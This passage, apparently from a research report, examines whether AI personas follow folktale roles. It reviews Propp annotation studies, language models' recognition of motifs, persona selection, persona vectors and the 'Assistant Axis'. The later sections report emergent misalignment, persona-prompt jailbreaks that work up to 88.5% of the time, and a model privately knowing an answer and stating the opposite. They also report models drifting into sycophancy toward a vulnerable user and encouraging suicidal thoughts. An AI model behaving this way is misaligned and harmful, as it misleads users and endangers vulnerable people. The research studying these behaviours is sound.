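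The students disagreed about roles too. In one tale, a labourer called Shabarsha threatens to evict the devils from a lake unless they pay rent, and tricks them out of all their wealth. Most students made Shabarsha the hero, but one made him both hero and villain, and another made him the villain and a little devil the hero. Bod and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed to the disagreement by describing the hero as someone "who is good", which is not part of Propp's definition. The students had to match both a trait and a story role to the same character, and in this tale the two conflict.

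In a second experiment, six students received the roles and only had to find the functions. Their lists were shorter, averaging 6.8 functions, but still no two matched. All six thought that Shabarsha's tale begins with a lack, whereas Propp recorded a villainy.

Yarlott and Finlayson (2016), in *ProppML*, objected that 45 minutes is too little training. They gave two Harvard students about 30 hours, which included reading Propp's whole book and annotating *The Swan-Geese* twice. The students then annotated 15 short tales separately. To measure agreement, Yarlott and Finlayson used kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

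$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters most for rare labels. If two annotators each mark nearly every sentence as having no villain, they might agree 90% of the time when chance alone would give 80%, and kappa would be only 0.5.

Kappa was 0.92 for functions and 0.63 for roles. The first number is less impressive than it looks because the annotators had Propp's own list of functions for each tale. They could change a label if they felt they had to, but their main job was to find the passage where each function occurred. They agreed less on this, scoring 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 if any overlap between their passages counted, and 0.27 if the markings had to be identical.

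The two annotators agreed perfectly on the function labels in the tale of Shabarsha, but their kappa for roles was 0.35, the lowest of the 15 tales. Readers can therefore agree on what happens in a story and still disagree on which character fills a role such as the villain.

A follow-up to the Amsterdam work, *Annotating with Propp's Morphology of the Folktale* (2014), describes four experiments and concludes that people can learn to apply the system reliably to simple tales, given enough time. That seems about right given the evidence as a whole. It supports the labelling reading of the hypothesis for simple tales, but chatbot transcripts are not simple tales. Trained people also agree less on roles, the part of Propp's system that matters most for personas.

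### Recovering Propp's categories from the tales

Before large language models, researchers asked whether a program could rediscover Propp's categories without being told what they were. *ProppLearner* (Finlayson, 2015) summarises one attempt, which used 15 tales in English translation, annotated with their events, the order of those events, and who did what to whom. The program started with the most specific description of the plots possible. It then repeatedly merged similar parts for as long as merging improved a score for how well the description fitted the tales.

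The resulting groups of events resembled Propp's functions quite closely. They scored between 0.511 and 0.714, depending on how the score was calculated, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The program did best on villainy or lack, struggle and victory, and the final reward.

This is some evidence for the first premise, that the catalogue captures real regularities. It is weaker than it may seem, because Finlayson took the program's rules for spotting similarities from Propp's descriptions of his own method, and people had corrected or written many of the annotations by hand. The result indicates that someone who follows Propp's procedure will arrive at something like Propp's functions, but leaves open whether a learner with a different procedure would.

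Jahan, Mittal and Finlayson (2021), in *Inducing Stereotypical Character Roles from Plot Structure*, tried the same thing with roles. They ran a clustering program on annotations of 46 Russian tales. The program sorts characters into groups without being given the names of the groups. One version used only the functions each character took part in. Another used only the tale's main words for the character, such as "witch" or "tsar". They then matched the groups to Propp's roles and scored them with $F_1$.

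$F_1$ combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of a program's positive answers that are right. *Recall* is the share of the true cases that it finds. If a corpus has ten donors, and a program labels eight characters as donors and is right about six of them, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

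A program can't get a high $F_1$ by labelling every character a donor, which would make its precision very low, or by labelling only the clearest donor, which would make its recall very low.

| Role | Words only | Functions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Villain | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Donor | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Helper | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Princess | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
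| Dispatcher | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Minor characters | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Overall | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Jahan and colleagues emphasise the overall result, where functions do much better than words. Most of that advantage comes from the minor characters, who are half of the total. But averaged over the six story roles, words score higher than functions, at 0.41 to 0.34.

This matters for the fourth premise, which requires roles to correlate with what characters are like. The words for a character are a crude stand-in for a trait profile, but they do help identify princesses and dispatchers, presumably because many princesses are called "princess" and many dispatchers "tsar". They give almost no information about donors. A donor can be a witch, an old man or a stove, and can be recognised only by its acts. If personas follow what characters are like, as the trait-similarity explanation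 holds, then the catalogue is most likely to add something for the donor role.

The corpus also gives some of the frequencies that the indexes lack. It marks 97 villains, 58 heroes, 50 helpers, 28 donors and only 2 false heroes. Jahan and colleagues left the false heroes out of the clustering because there were so few. The false hero is the closest role in Propp's list to an assistant who turns out to have been false all along, so the frequency reading predicts very few such assistants.

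### Language models as folklorists

Those programs needed tales that people had already taken apart. A language model can start from the plain text.

#### Motifs

The *Cinderella* study, *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs*, compared GPT-4.5 Preview's answers with human judgements on 15 motifs in 13 versions of the tale. The model read each whole tale, answered yes or no for each motif, and matched the human judgements 98% of the time. Most of these motifs are absent from most versions, so a program that always answered "no" would probably be right more than half the time, but it would not get near 98%.

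The model's comments are more informative than the score. When asked about helpful birds, it sometimes answered "no" and added that the helper was a cow or a bull. These comments identified a different animal doing the same job, which is the kind of substitution Propp built his system on.

The researchers then ran the model on 110 versions, 33 of them in Slovene. In the other 77, only three of the 15 motifs were common: the cruel stepmother (75%), the stepdaughter heroine (70%) and the slipper test (66%). Someone who predicted glass shoes from the standard summary of *Cinderella* would therefore usually be wrong. Replacing the motifs with broader ones from higher in Thompson's index, such as "cruel relatives", improved coverage but caused new problems. "Stepdaughter heroine" became "victorious youngest child", which the model applied literally, excluding heroines who were not the youngest.

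Most of the Slovene versions had not been classified before, yet 29 of the 33 fell into the same large group as most of the international ones. This makes it less likely that the model was merely repeating what scholars had written about famous texts.

Alyami and Finlayson set models a harder task, judging whether single sentences from the *Arabian Nights* expressed a given motif. Four annotators checked 58,450 sentence-motif pairs and found 2,670 in which the sentence expressed the motif, covering 200 motifs. The researchers trained several models on 140 of the motifs and tested them on 30 others. The best model, the fairly small Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reached an $F_1$ of 0.85. Without the extra training or any examples, the same model scored 0.74 and a similar one, Mistral 7B, scored 0.61.

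Motifs are much easier to recognise when the text expresses them directly. The best model scored 0.90 on direct expressions, such as "The Almighty provided him with seven daughters" for the motif "seven daughters", but 0.72 on indirect ones. People also agreed less about the indirect expressions, with a kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.85 for the direct ones. For example, the *Arabian Nights* expresses "resourcefulness" by having a group of men spend a month secretly building a raft. Traits are often expressed indirectly like this, because a storyteller can simply mention a viper but usually has to show that somebody is resourceful. The motifs closest to a persona may therefore be the hardest for both people and models to recognise.

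The $F_1$ of 0.85 also depends on the test, in which half of the sentences contained the motif, compared with fewer than 5% of all the annotated pairs. The model's precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.84 imply that it wrongly flags about 14% of sentences without the motif. In 1,000 pairs with the natural proportions, about 46 would contain the motif, and the model would find 38 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 130 of the other 954, so its precision would fall to about 23%. Running this model over chatbot transcripts, where folktale motifs are presumably even rarer, would produce a long list of mostly wrong matches.

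#### Propp's functions

Functions are more abstract than motifs, and early chatbots identified them poorly. Gervás and Méndez (2024), in *Tagging Narrative with Propp's Character Functions Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT and Gemini label the functions in summaries of 11 tales that Propp had analysed himself. Precision ranged from 0.37 to 0.46 and recall from 0.22 to 0.34, even though the researchers accepted any label that could reasonably refer to the right function. Adding definitions of all the functions to the prompt slightly improved Gemini's results and slightly worsened ChatGPT's.

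When the researchers asked ChatGPT for Propp's functions, it listed exactly 31 items, but seven were roles and five were not Propp's. Villainy, exposure and punishment were among the twelve functions missing. In one tale, an old woman takes some fine linen to the tsar, and ChatGPT labelled this "Delivery". In Propp's system, delivery is the moment when the villain gets information about the victim, so ChatGPT seems to have used the ordinary meaning of the word. It made much the same mistake after it was given the definition.

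Both chatbots are now several generations old, so their scores aren't a good guide to what current models can do. Even at the time, the scores were weak evidence against the second premise, because it requires a model to have learned the pattern and a labelling test mostly measures whether it knows Propp's terms. Most of the chatbots' labels (66% to 78%) had some sensible connection to the events, so they were following the stories, but they were bad at the terminology. People use past participles correctly without knowing what a past participle is, and a model could likewise have learned that interdictions lead to violations without being able to name either.

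#### Roles from memory

*Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) comes closer to testing what models have retained from training, because it didn't give them any story to read. It started from the critic Northrop Frye's division of stories into comedy, romance, tragedy and satire, and defined a protagonist, mentor, antagonist and companion for each genre, making sixteen roles. The romance roles are the hero, donor, villain and "faithful victim", so this part of the scheme is close to Propp's.

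Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the title and genre of a work and a proposed character for each role, and had to say whether each character was the main holder of that role. The test covered 40 works, with 160 pairings that the researchers considered right and 30 that they considered wrong. Because right pairings outnumbered wrong ones, the researchers used *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of how often a model accepts right pairings and how often it rejects wrong ones. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

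The mean across the models was 82.5%. By role, scores ranged from 99.2% for the nonconformist in satire (such as Winston Smith in *1984*) to 52.5% for the "rebellion partner". The hero scored 89.2%, the villain 87.5%, the donor 80.8% and the faithful victim 64.4%. The models have therefore learned a good deal about who does what in well-known stories. They may have learned some of it from study guides and reviews, whose writers often identify the villain outright.

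The test's weak point is its answer key. GPT-5.2 proposed the works, the correct pairings and the deliberately wrong ones, and the researchers then reviewed them. They sensibly left GPT-5.2 out of the test, but the key still has some odd entries. It lists Edgar Linton as the hero of *Wuthering Heights* and Anna Scott, the film star the hero falls in love with, as the villain of *Notting Hill*. Models lost marks for rejecting these pairings, though many readers would reject them too. Scores are also biased upward because the prompt asked GPT-5.2 for works whose characters *clearly* fill the four roles, so the test probably has fewer awkward stories than a random selection of novels would.

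The lowest score, 52.5% for the rebellion partner, depends on the difference between roles and traits. In *Brave New World*, the answer key gives this role to Bernard Marx and marks his friend Helmholtz Watson as a planted error. Five of the six models accepted Helmholtz, and no model accepted any other wrong pairing for this role. Without this item, the score rises to about 73%.

The models' reasons, as Soares de Lima and colleagues report them, were that Helmholtz joins in the actual rebellion, while Bernard acts out of self-interest and cowardice. The first reason is about what a character does for the plot, but the second is about what he is like, even though the instructions told the models to concentrate on plot. The Amsterdam students similarly hesitated to call a swindler the hero. Both people and models seem to use traits to work out roles, at least when the plot leaves room for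 doubt. This mildly supports the fourth premise, since it suggests that roles and traits are linked in what models have learned, but it also makes it harder to show that roles matter apart from traits.

### The stories that models write

Recognition tests favour a model because someone else has already chosen the story or role. A model that can recognise a structure may not use it when no story or role is given.

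Refsum, who compared the Norwegian variants of "The Robber Bridegroom", also had chatbots generate 32 tales. Prompts that named the folktale gave different results from prompts that used its ATU number. To a folklorist, both refer to the same plot, so a model that had learned which number belongs to which plot should respond to both in the same way.

The difference is not very surprising, because people retell, adapt and discuss a tale under its name, while its number appears mostly in indexes and scholarly articles. A model can therefore have learned a plot well but connect it only weakly to its number. This makes ATU numbers a poor tool for predicting or steering a model's behaviour. An experimenter who wants a model to follow the plot of type 955 would do better to describe the plot than to give the number.

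When the prompt doesn't ask for a particular tale, the stories a language model writes look very unlike a folktale collection. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt asked only for a 1,500-word story of the given nationality. The stories contained plenty of national symbols, but most had much the same plot, in which the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. The stories had almost no romance and played down real-world conflicts.

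In Propp's terms, such a story has a lack, often a return, and an end to the lack. It has no obvious place for a villain, a struggle, a pursuit or a false hero. It follows Propp's rules but uses only the mildest functions on his list. In the annotated Russian tales, by contrast, villains outnumber heroes by five to three.

#### Where the villains went

The model probably did learn to build a plot around conflict, so a lack of this ability is an unlikely explanation. Pretraining text is full of murders, betrayals and wars, and the models in the Frye study easily recalled who the villains were.

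Post-training is a more likely explanation for the missing villains. A user who asks gpt-4o-mini for a story is talking to the Assistant, and the story is one of the Assistant's replies. Developers reward replies that are helpful and inoffensive, including stories, and a story that avoids massacres and ends happily is unlikely to upset anyone. On the simulator view, the model is simulating the Assistant as an author, and a gentle, agreeable author tells gentle, agreeable stories. The missing villains would then be evidence about the storyteller's persona rather than the model's knowledge of plots.

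But the prompt could also be responsible. Asking for a story about a nationality may call up the tone of a tourist brochure or a school reader, and 1,500 words leaves little room for a conflict as large as a war. Or the model may repeatedly produce a bland plot because that plot is more likely than any single dramatic one, even though most stories in the training text are not bland.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same openings to the base and post-trained versions of one model and counting how many continuations contain a villainy. If post-training removes the villains, the base version should write more of them. If the prompt is the cause, both versions should write mild stories from the nationality prompt and darker ones from an opening about a locked room. Without such a comparison, the gpt-4o-mini stories show how one finished product writes by default, which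 is a poor guide to what it learned in pretraining.

### Recognising, writing and playing a role

People can be good at one of these and bad at the others. A critic, for example, may spot a false hero in the first chapter and be unable to write one. For a language model, the three abilities correspond to three different predictions:

- **recognising**: $P(\text{role label} \mid \text{story, question about roles})$
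- **writing**: $P(\text{next events} \mid \text{story so far})$
- **playing**: $P(\text{Assistant's next line} \mid \text{conversation so far})$

The same parameters produce all three, so they are probably related. But each depends on different text, and training can change one without changing the others. For example, a model that has learned never to threaten a user can still write a threatening letter for a character in a thriller and explain that the letter writer is the villain.

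Most of the evidence in this section is about recognising folktale structure, and it is fairly strong, at least for motifs and for the main characters of famous works. There is less evidence about writing, and it suggests that what a model writes by default can be very different from what it can recognise. None of these studies examined the Assistant's persona, so they can support the second premise but provide almost no evidence about the fourth.

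They do suggest a way to test it. Suppose a researcher writes a long exchange in which a helper gains someone's trust, quietly takes credit for that person's work and then gets a chance to ruin them. The model could receive the exchange in three forms. In the first, the model reads it as a finished scene and labels the helper's role. In the second, the model reads it as a scene in a novel, with invented names, and writes what happens next. In the third, the helper's lines appear as the Assistant's own earlier replies, and the model writes the next one.

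If the model answers "false hero" in the first form and writes a betrayal in the second, it has learned the pattern. If the Assistant also betrays the user in the third, the pattern extends to the persona, though the researcher would still need to test a version with the same traits and a different plot to rule out trait similarity. If the Assistant instead apologises and gives the credit back, the model has learned the pattern but does not apply it to its own conversation.

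## Personas and the characters that models resemble

The third premise of the folktale hypothesis is that the Assistant comes from the characters that the model learned in pretraining. If so, post-training should mostly rearrange material that the model already had. Marks and colleagues develop this idea as the *persona selection model*, and two other groups have looked for this material inside models. A third group asked models to rate their own personalities and looked up which fictional characters have similar ratings.

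### Selecting one character from many

In the persona selection model, a base model that has to write the Assistant's lines starts with a range of hypotheses about who the Assistant is. The Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$, and counts as evidence for the personas likely to respond that way. Written as Bayes' rule, this is

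$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{persona}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{persona})$$

Suppose the training examples are programming answers with a security hole that nobody asked for. With invented numbers, the update might look like this:

| Persona | Probability before | Chance of adding the hole | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | under 0.1% |
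| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |

Real training changes the parameters in much smaller steps, but the example illustrates how emergent misalignment could arise. It also explains a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. If the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, all three personas would probably supply it, so the middle column would be nearly the same for all three and the probabilities would hardly change. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned.

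The conversation then narrows the range of possible characters further, as in the game of twenty questions, so the Assistant can be a different character in different conversations. Post-training can also teach skills that no character in the pretraining text had, such as the exact syntax for operating a developer's software tools. The theory treats these as skills the Assistant has learned.

### Evidence for persona selection

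Some of the evidence comes from training with surprising side effects. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, a model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of American states as 38, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

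In the bird example, the model seems to have generalized from the bird names to the speaker's whole situation, including the century, which is not a character trait. If training can select a historical period, perhaps it can also select a plot, but the bird example is too little evidence to conclude that.

Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining sugar cravings, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. The first case is weak evidence that the model was simulating a human, since people usually write "our ancestors" when they explain sugar cravings and a model could pick up the phrase without simulating anyone. The blazer is harder to explain that way because it is a sensible detail for a human shopkeeper to mention but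 a very odd one for software.

The third kind of evidence comes from a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can find directions in these lists that correspond to particular concepts. A *persona feature* is a direction that corresponds to a kind of character. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when a model reads about people with those traits, and strengthening them makes the Assistant show the same traits. The "toxic persona" feature, which affects emergent misalignment, is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled video game characters, are often active while the Assistant is talking.

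This is good evidence that models reuse what they learned in pretraining, but it may overstate how much. Marks and colleagues point out that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, in which case the method would mostly find reuse.

### Evidence that fits less well

Language models make some mistakes that are not much like a person's. Models with strong mathematical abilities have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 privately worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C. A chemist in the novel will get the boiling point wrong, but the novelist is still trying to portray a chemist.

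They also blame faults in how the model portrays the Assistant when strings of near-gibberish make the model comply with harmful requests. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because little evidence can count against it if humanlike behaviour supports it and strange behaviour is treated as a faulty portrayal.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. The user would offer a pleasant mathematics task if the coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model stayed near 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the text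 even during the user's turn.

A small share of features, under 1% in one study, exist only after post-training. Many of them relate to refusals and other behaviour specific to chatbots. It isn't clear whether these features extend the Assistant's character or do something else.

### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything an AI product does, and they describe several possibilities. The *operating system* view resembles janus's idea of the model as a simulator with no goals of its own. In the *shoggoth* view, named after a tentacled monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

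A *router*, which switches between personas, is somewhere in between. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the product misleads people even though neither Alice nor Bob lies.

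The most important possibility for a theory about folktales is *narrative agency*. The model may be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is a character, and that story may turn out badly. Marks and colleagues give the example of *Breaking Bad*, a television series whose sympathetic hero becomes corrupt. An Assistant in such a story could be sincerely helpful now and later become harmful because of the plot, without having planned to.

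Plot matters separately from character only on this view, so the fourth premise depends on something like it. Marks and colleagues have no experiment that separates it from the other views. The coin result fits it, because a model may have learned to continue stories in ways that suit the Assistant. But they note that the result also fits a shoggoth that shares the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits affecting everything the model writes.

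They expect heavier post-training to leave more room for goals that belong to no persona. But they did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### When persona features form

If post-training selects from existing characters, base models should already contain the relevant persona features. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for features for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B. This is an open model whose developers have published copies saved at many points during pretraining.

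Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. They repeated this with a description of the opposite kind of person. A second model, acting as judge, kept only coherent responses that expressed the intended trait. The researchers averaged the activations over each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other:

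$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then *steered* the model by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to its activations as it wrote. If its answers to ordinary questions became more evil, they had found a usable persona feature.

Usable features appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent sentences. Traits developed at different times. Evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. This difference is plausible, since cruelty online is often very simple and joking takes some skill.

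Features from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chatbot, even though they changed considerably later in training. The earliest features had a *cosine similarity* of about 0.3 to their final versions. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions among thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so 0.3 is a real resemblance.

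Post-training made the features less effective without erasing them. The largest reductions in evil and sycophancy came during direct preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available copy was saved 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

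In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to stories, the researchers extracted the evil feature separately from descriptions of what Alex would do, dialogue with Alex, and narration about Alex. They then measured how much each version increased evil in the base model's writing, on a scale from 0 to 100. The feature from narration raised evil in dialogue by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the feature from dialogue. Individual answers varied too much for that difference to be meaningful, but the feature clearly carried over from narration to dialogue. The dialogue feature raised evil in narration by only 3.7 points, which could be chance.

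This supports the third premise for traits, but it doesn't identify which texts the model learned about evil from. Even after only 0.22% of pretraining, the model had presumably been trained on forum arguments and news reports as well as fiction, and nobody trained a comparison model without the fiction. The four features are also single traits, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open whether whole characters develop the same way.

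### Mapping the Assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied many more kinds of character and asked where the Assistant lies among them. They applied a five-step procedure to three chat models whose internals are open to researchers: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. With help from Claude, they made a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle, ghost and hive. For each role, Claude wrote five *system prompts*, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation.
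2. They wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses for each role.
3. A judge model sorted the responses by how fully they played the role. The researchers discarded those that didn't play it at all.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get a *role vector*. A role could have two vectors, one from responses that played it fully and one from responses in which the model still identified itself as an AI.
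5. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

Each model had 377 to 463 role vectors, and just 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the differences among them. The first direction was also similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 in the roles' positions along it.

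Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end of the direction. The researchers then located the ordinary Assistant on it from responses they had not used to find the direction. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the Assistant was within 0.03 of that end. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle. So the main difference among these characters, as the models represent them, is how much they resemble the Assistant.

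For their later experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly:

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of all fully played roles. This direction was close to the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle of each model.

#### What lies at the far end

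The five most extreme roles at the far end were bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet and romantic for Gemma. For Qwen they were bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile and actor, and for Llama they were ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard. The trickster, a familiar figure in folklore, appears on two of the three lists. Overall, these roles seem to be dramatic, solitary or strange, and few are especially wicked.

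The axis runs from the Assistant to the average of 275 roles. Most of those roles are harmless, so the far end is unlikely to be a villain. A list with more clerks and fewer ghosts would have produced a somewhat different axis. The far end may partly represent wholehearted acting, regardless of the character.

Villainous roles stand out more clearly along a different direction, Qwen's third component, which runs from caregiver, counsellor and healer to hacker, spy and saboteur. The Assistant fell between these extremes, so becoming less like the Assistant and becoming more like a saboteur are largely separate changes.

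Lu and colleagues also compared *angel* with *demon*. Both were about equally far from the Assistant, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers. This is a useful check on theories of opposites, because characters at the same distance along the axis can have opposite values. In this report's terms, movement away from the Assistant is drift, and whether it is also a flip depends on which character the model moves towards.

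#### Steering along the axis

When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the Assistant persona, the models became more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Without steering, Qwen would play an economist while explaining that it was a language model from Alibaba. With steering, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, while Llama took on human and nonhuman characters about equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

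The researchers also tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigns the model a persona likely to answer it. These prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the success rate considerably, often because the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Steering away from the Assistant increased the rate only slightly, which again suggests that the end opposite the Assistant is not particularly villainous.

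Experiments on base models give the best indication of where the Assistant comes from. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama, used it to steer base models, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models more often completed the sentences as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. This supports the third premise, but the characters are professionals rather than folktale figures.

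### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

The user's most recent message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that response moved from the previous one. This is evidence against the idea that drift develops gradually, like a plot. It suggests that the model's position depends largely on what the user has just asked, although the user's message also depends on the conversation so far. The axis measures only resemblance to the Assistant, so it could miss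 a change of story role that left this resemblance intact.

This movement can be reversed. In one case, the researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and its responses moved away from the Assistant. They moved further when the user asked about the broker's past, but returned to the Assistant's usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations. When the user then asked how to get a false passport, Qwen refused about half the time.

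To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 2,750 opening exchanges that placed it at various points on the axis, then followed each with harmful questions. Position correlated moderately with harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52 across their tests, which means it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, while those far from it could be harmful or harmless.

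In some simulated conversations, models behaved harmfully even though no one had asked them to play a bad character. When a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". It promised a lonely user that it would be there forever and did not encourage contact with other people. Llama eventually encouraged another user's suicidal thoughts.

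In these transcripts the model's manner stays warm, and nothing reveals an earlier kindness as a trick. Excessive agreement with a vulnerable person explains the behaviour at least as well as a comparison to the false helper or the suitor who lures a young woman into the forest, which a reader might recognise from the catalogues. It also doesn't require assuming that the model is hiding malice.

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift, called *activation capping*. If $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation, $\mathbf{a}$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a minimum value, then

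$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{a} \cdot \min(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{a} - \tau,\ 0)$$

For example, if the minimum is 5 and the activation has a value of 3 along the axis, the formula adds 2 in the Assistant's direction. If the value is 6, nothing changes. With the best settings, harmful responses to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60% without a loss of ability on four standard tests. The method can be used without knowing what the model is drifting towards, so it does not require a list of villains.

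None of the three models was among the most capable even when Lu and colleagues tested them, and none used extended reasoning. The users were also simulated. The finding that certain subjects cause drift is fairly convincing because it held for all three models, but the drift could be much larger or smaller in current products.

### A map of 2,000 fictional characters

Lu and colleagues chose their own roles, whereas *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, by Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues, used audience ratings of existing characters. An online personality quiz had collected ratings of 2,000 characters on 464 pairs of opposed traits, such as kind and cruel or orderly and chaotic. The researchers applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, and found that six directions account for 74.6% of the variation, according to *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026).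 They then named the ends of each direction.

| Direction | Traits at the first end | Traits at the second end | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool–Hero | Weak, incompetent, lazy, stupid | Powerful, capable, purposeful, intelligent | 24.4% |
| Angel–Demon | Safe, pure, virtuous, humble | Dangerous, depraved, corrupt, arrogant | 20.4% |
| Traditionalist–Adventurer | Serious, predictable, humourless | Playful, unpredictable, funny | 14.6% |
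| Lone Wolf–Diva | Rugged, stoic, independent | Refined, dramatic, dependent | 6.2% |
| Outcast–Sophisticate | Unlucky, unsophisticated, traumatised | Fortunate, sophisticated, confident | 5.1% |
| Brute–Geek | Physical, mainstream, simple-minded | Intellectual, weird, complex | 3.8% |

The names can be misleading, because a "Hero" in this scheme is someone capable and purposeful, whose opposite is a Fool. *Ousiometrics* (2021) notes that the Hero and Demon axes are at right angles, so a character can easily be both. A brilliant, determined murderer, for example, would score highly on each.

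Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, placed 22 language models on this map. They asked each model to rate its usual behaviour on each of the 464 trait pairs, from 0 for the left-hand trait to 100 for the right-hand one, using a separate request for each pair.

#### A worked projection

The researchers turn these ratings into archetype scores by first subtracting 50 from each rating and dividing by 100, so that a neutral answer becomes 0. For each direction, they then multiply each adjusted rating by that trait's weight and add up the products. In matrix form, this is $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{U}^\top \mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the adjusted ratings and each column of $\mathbf{U}$ holds the weights for one direction.

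A toy version with four traits and two directions shows the arithmetic. The ratings and weights are invented.

| Trait at 100 | Rating | Adjusted | Hero weight | Demon weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 92 | 0.42 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Purposeful | 80 | 0.30 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
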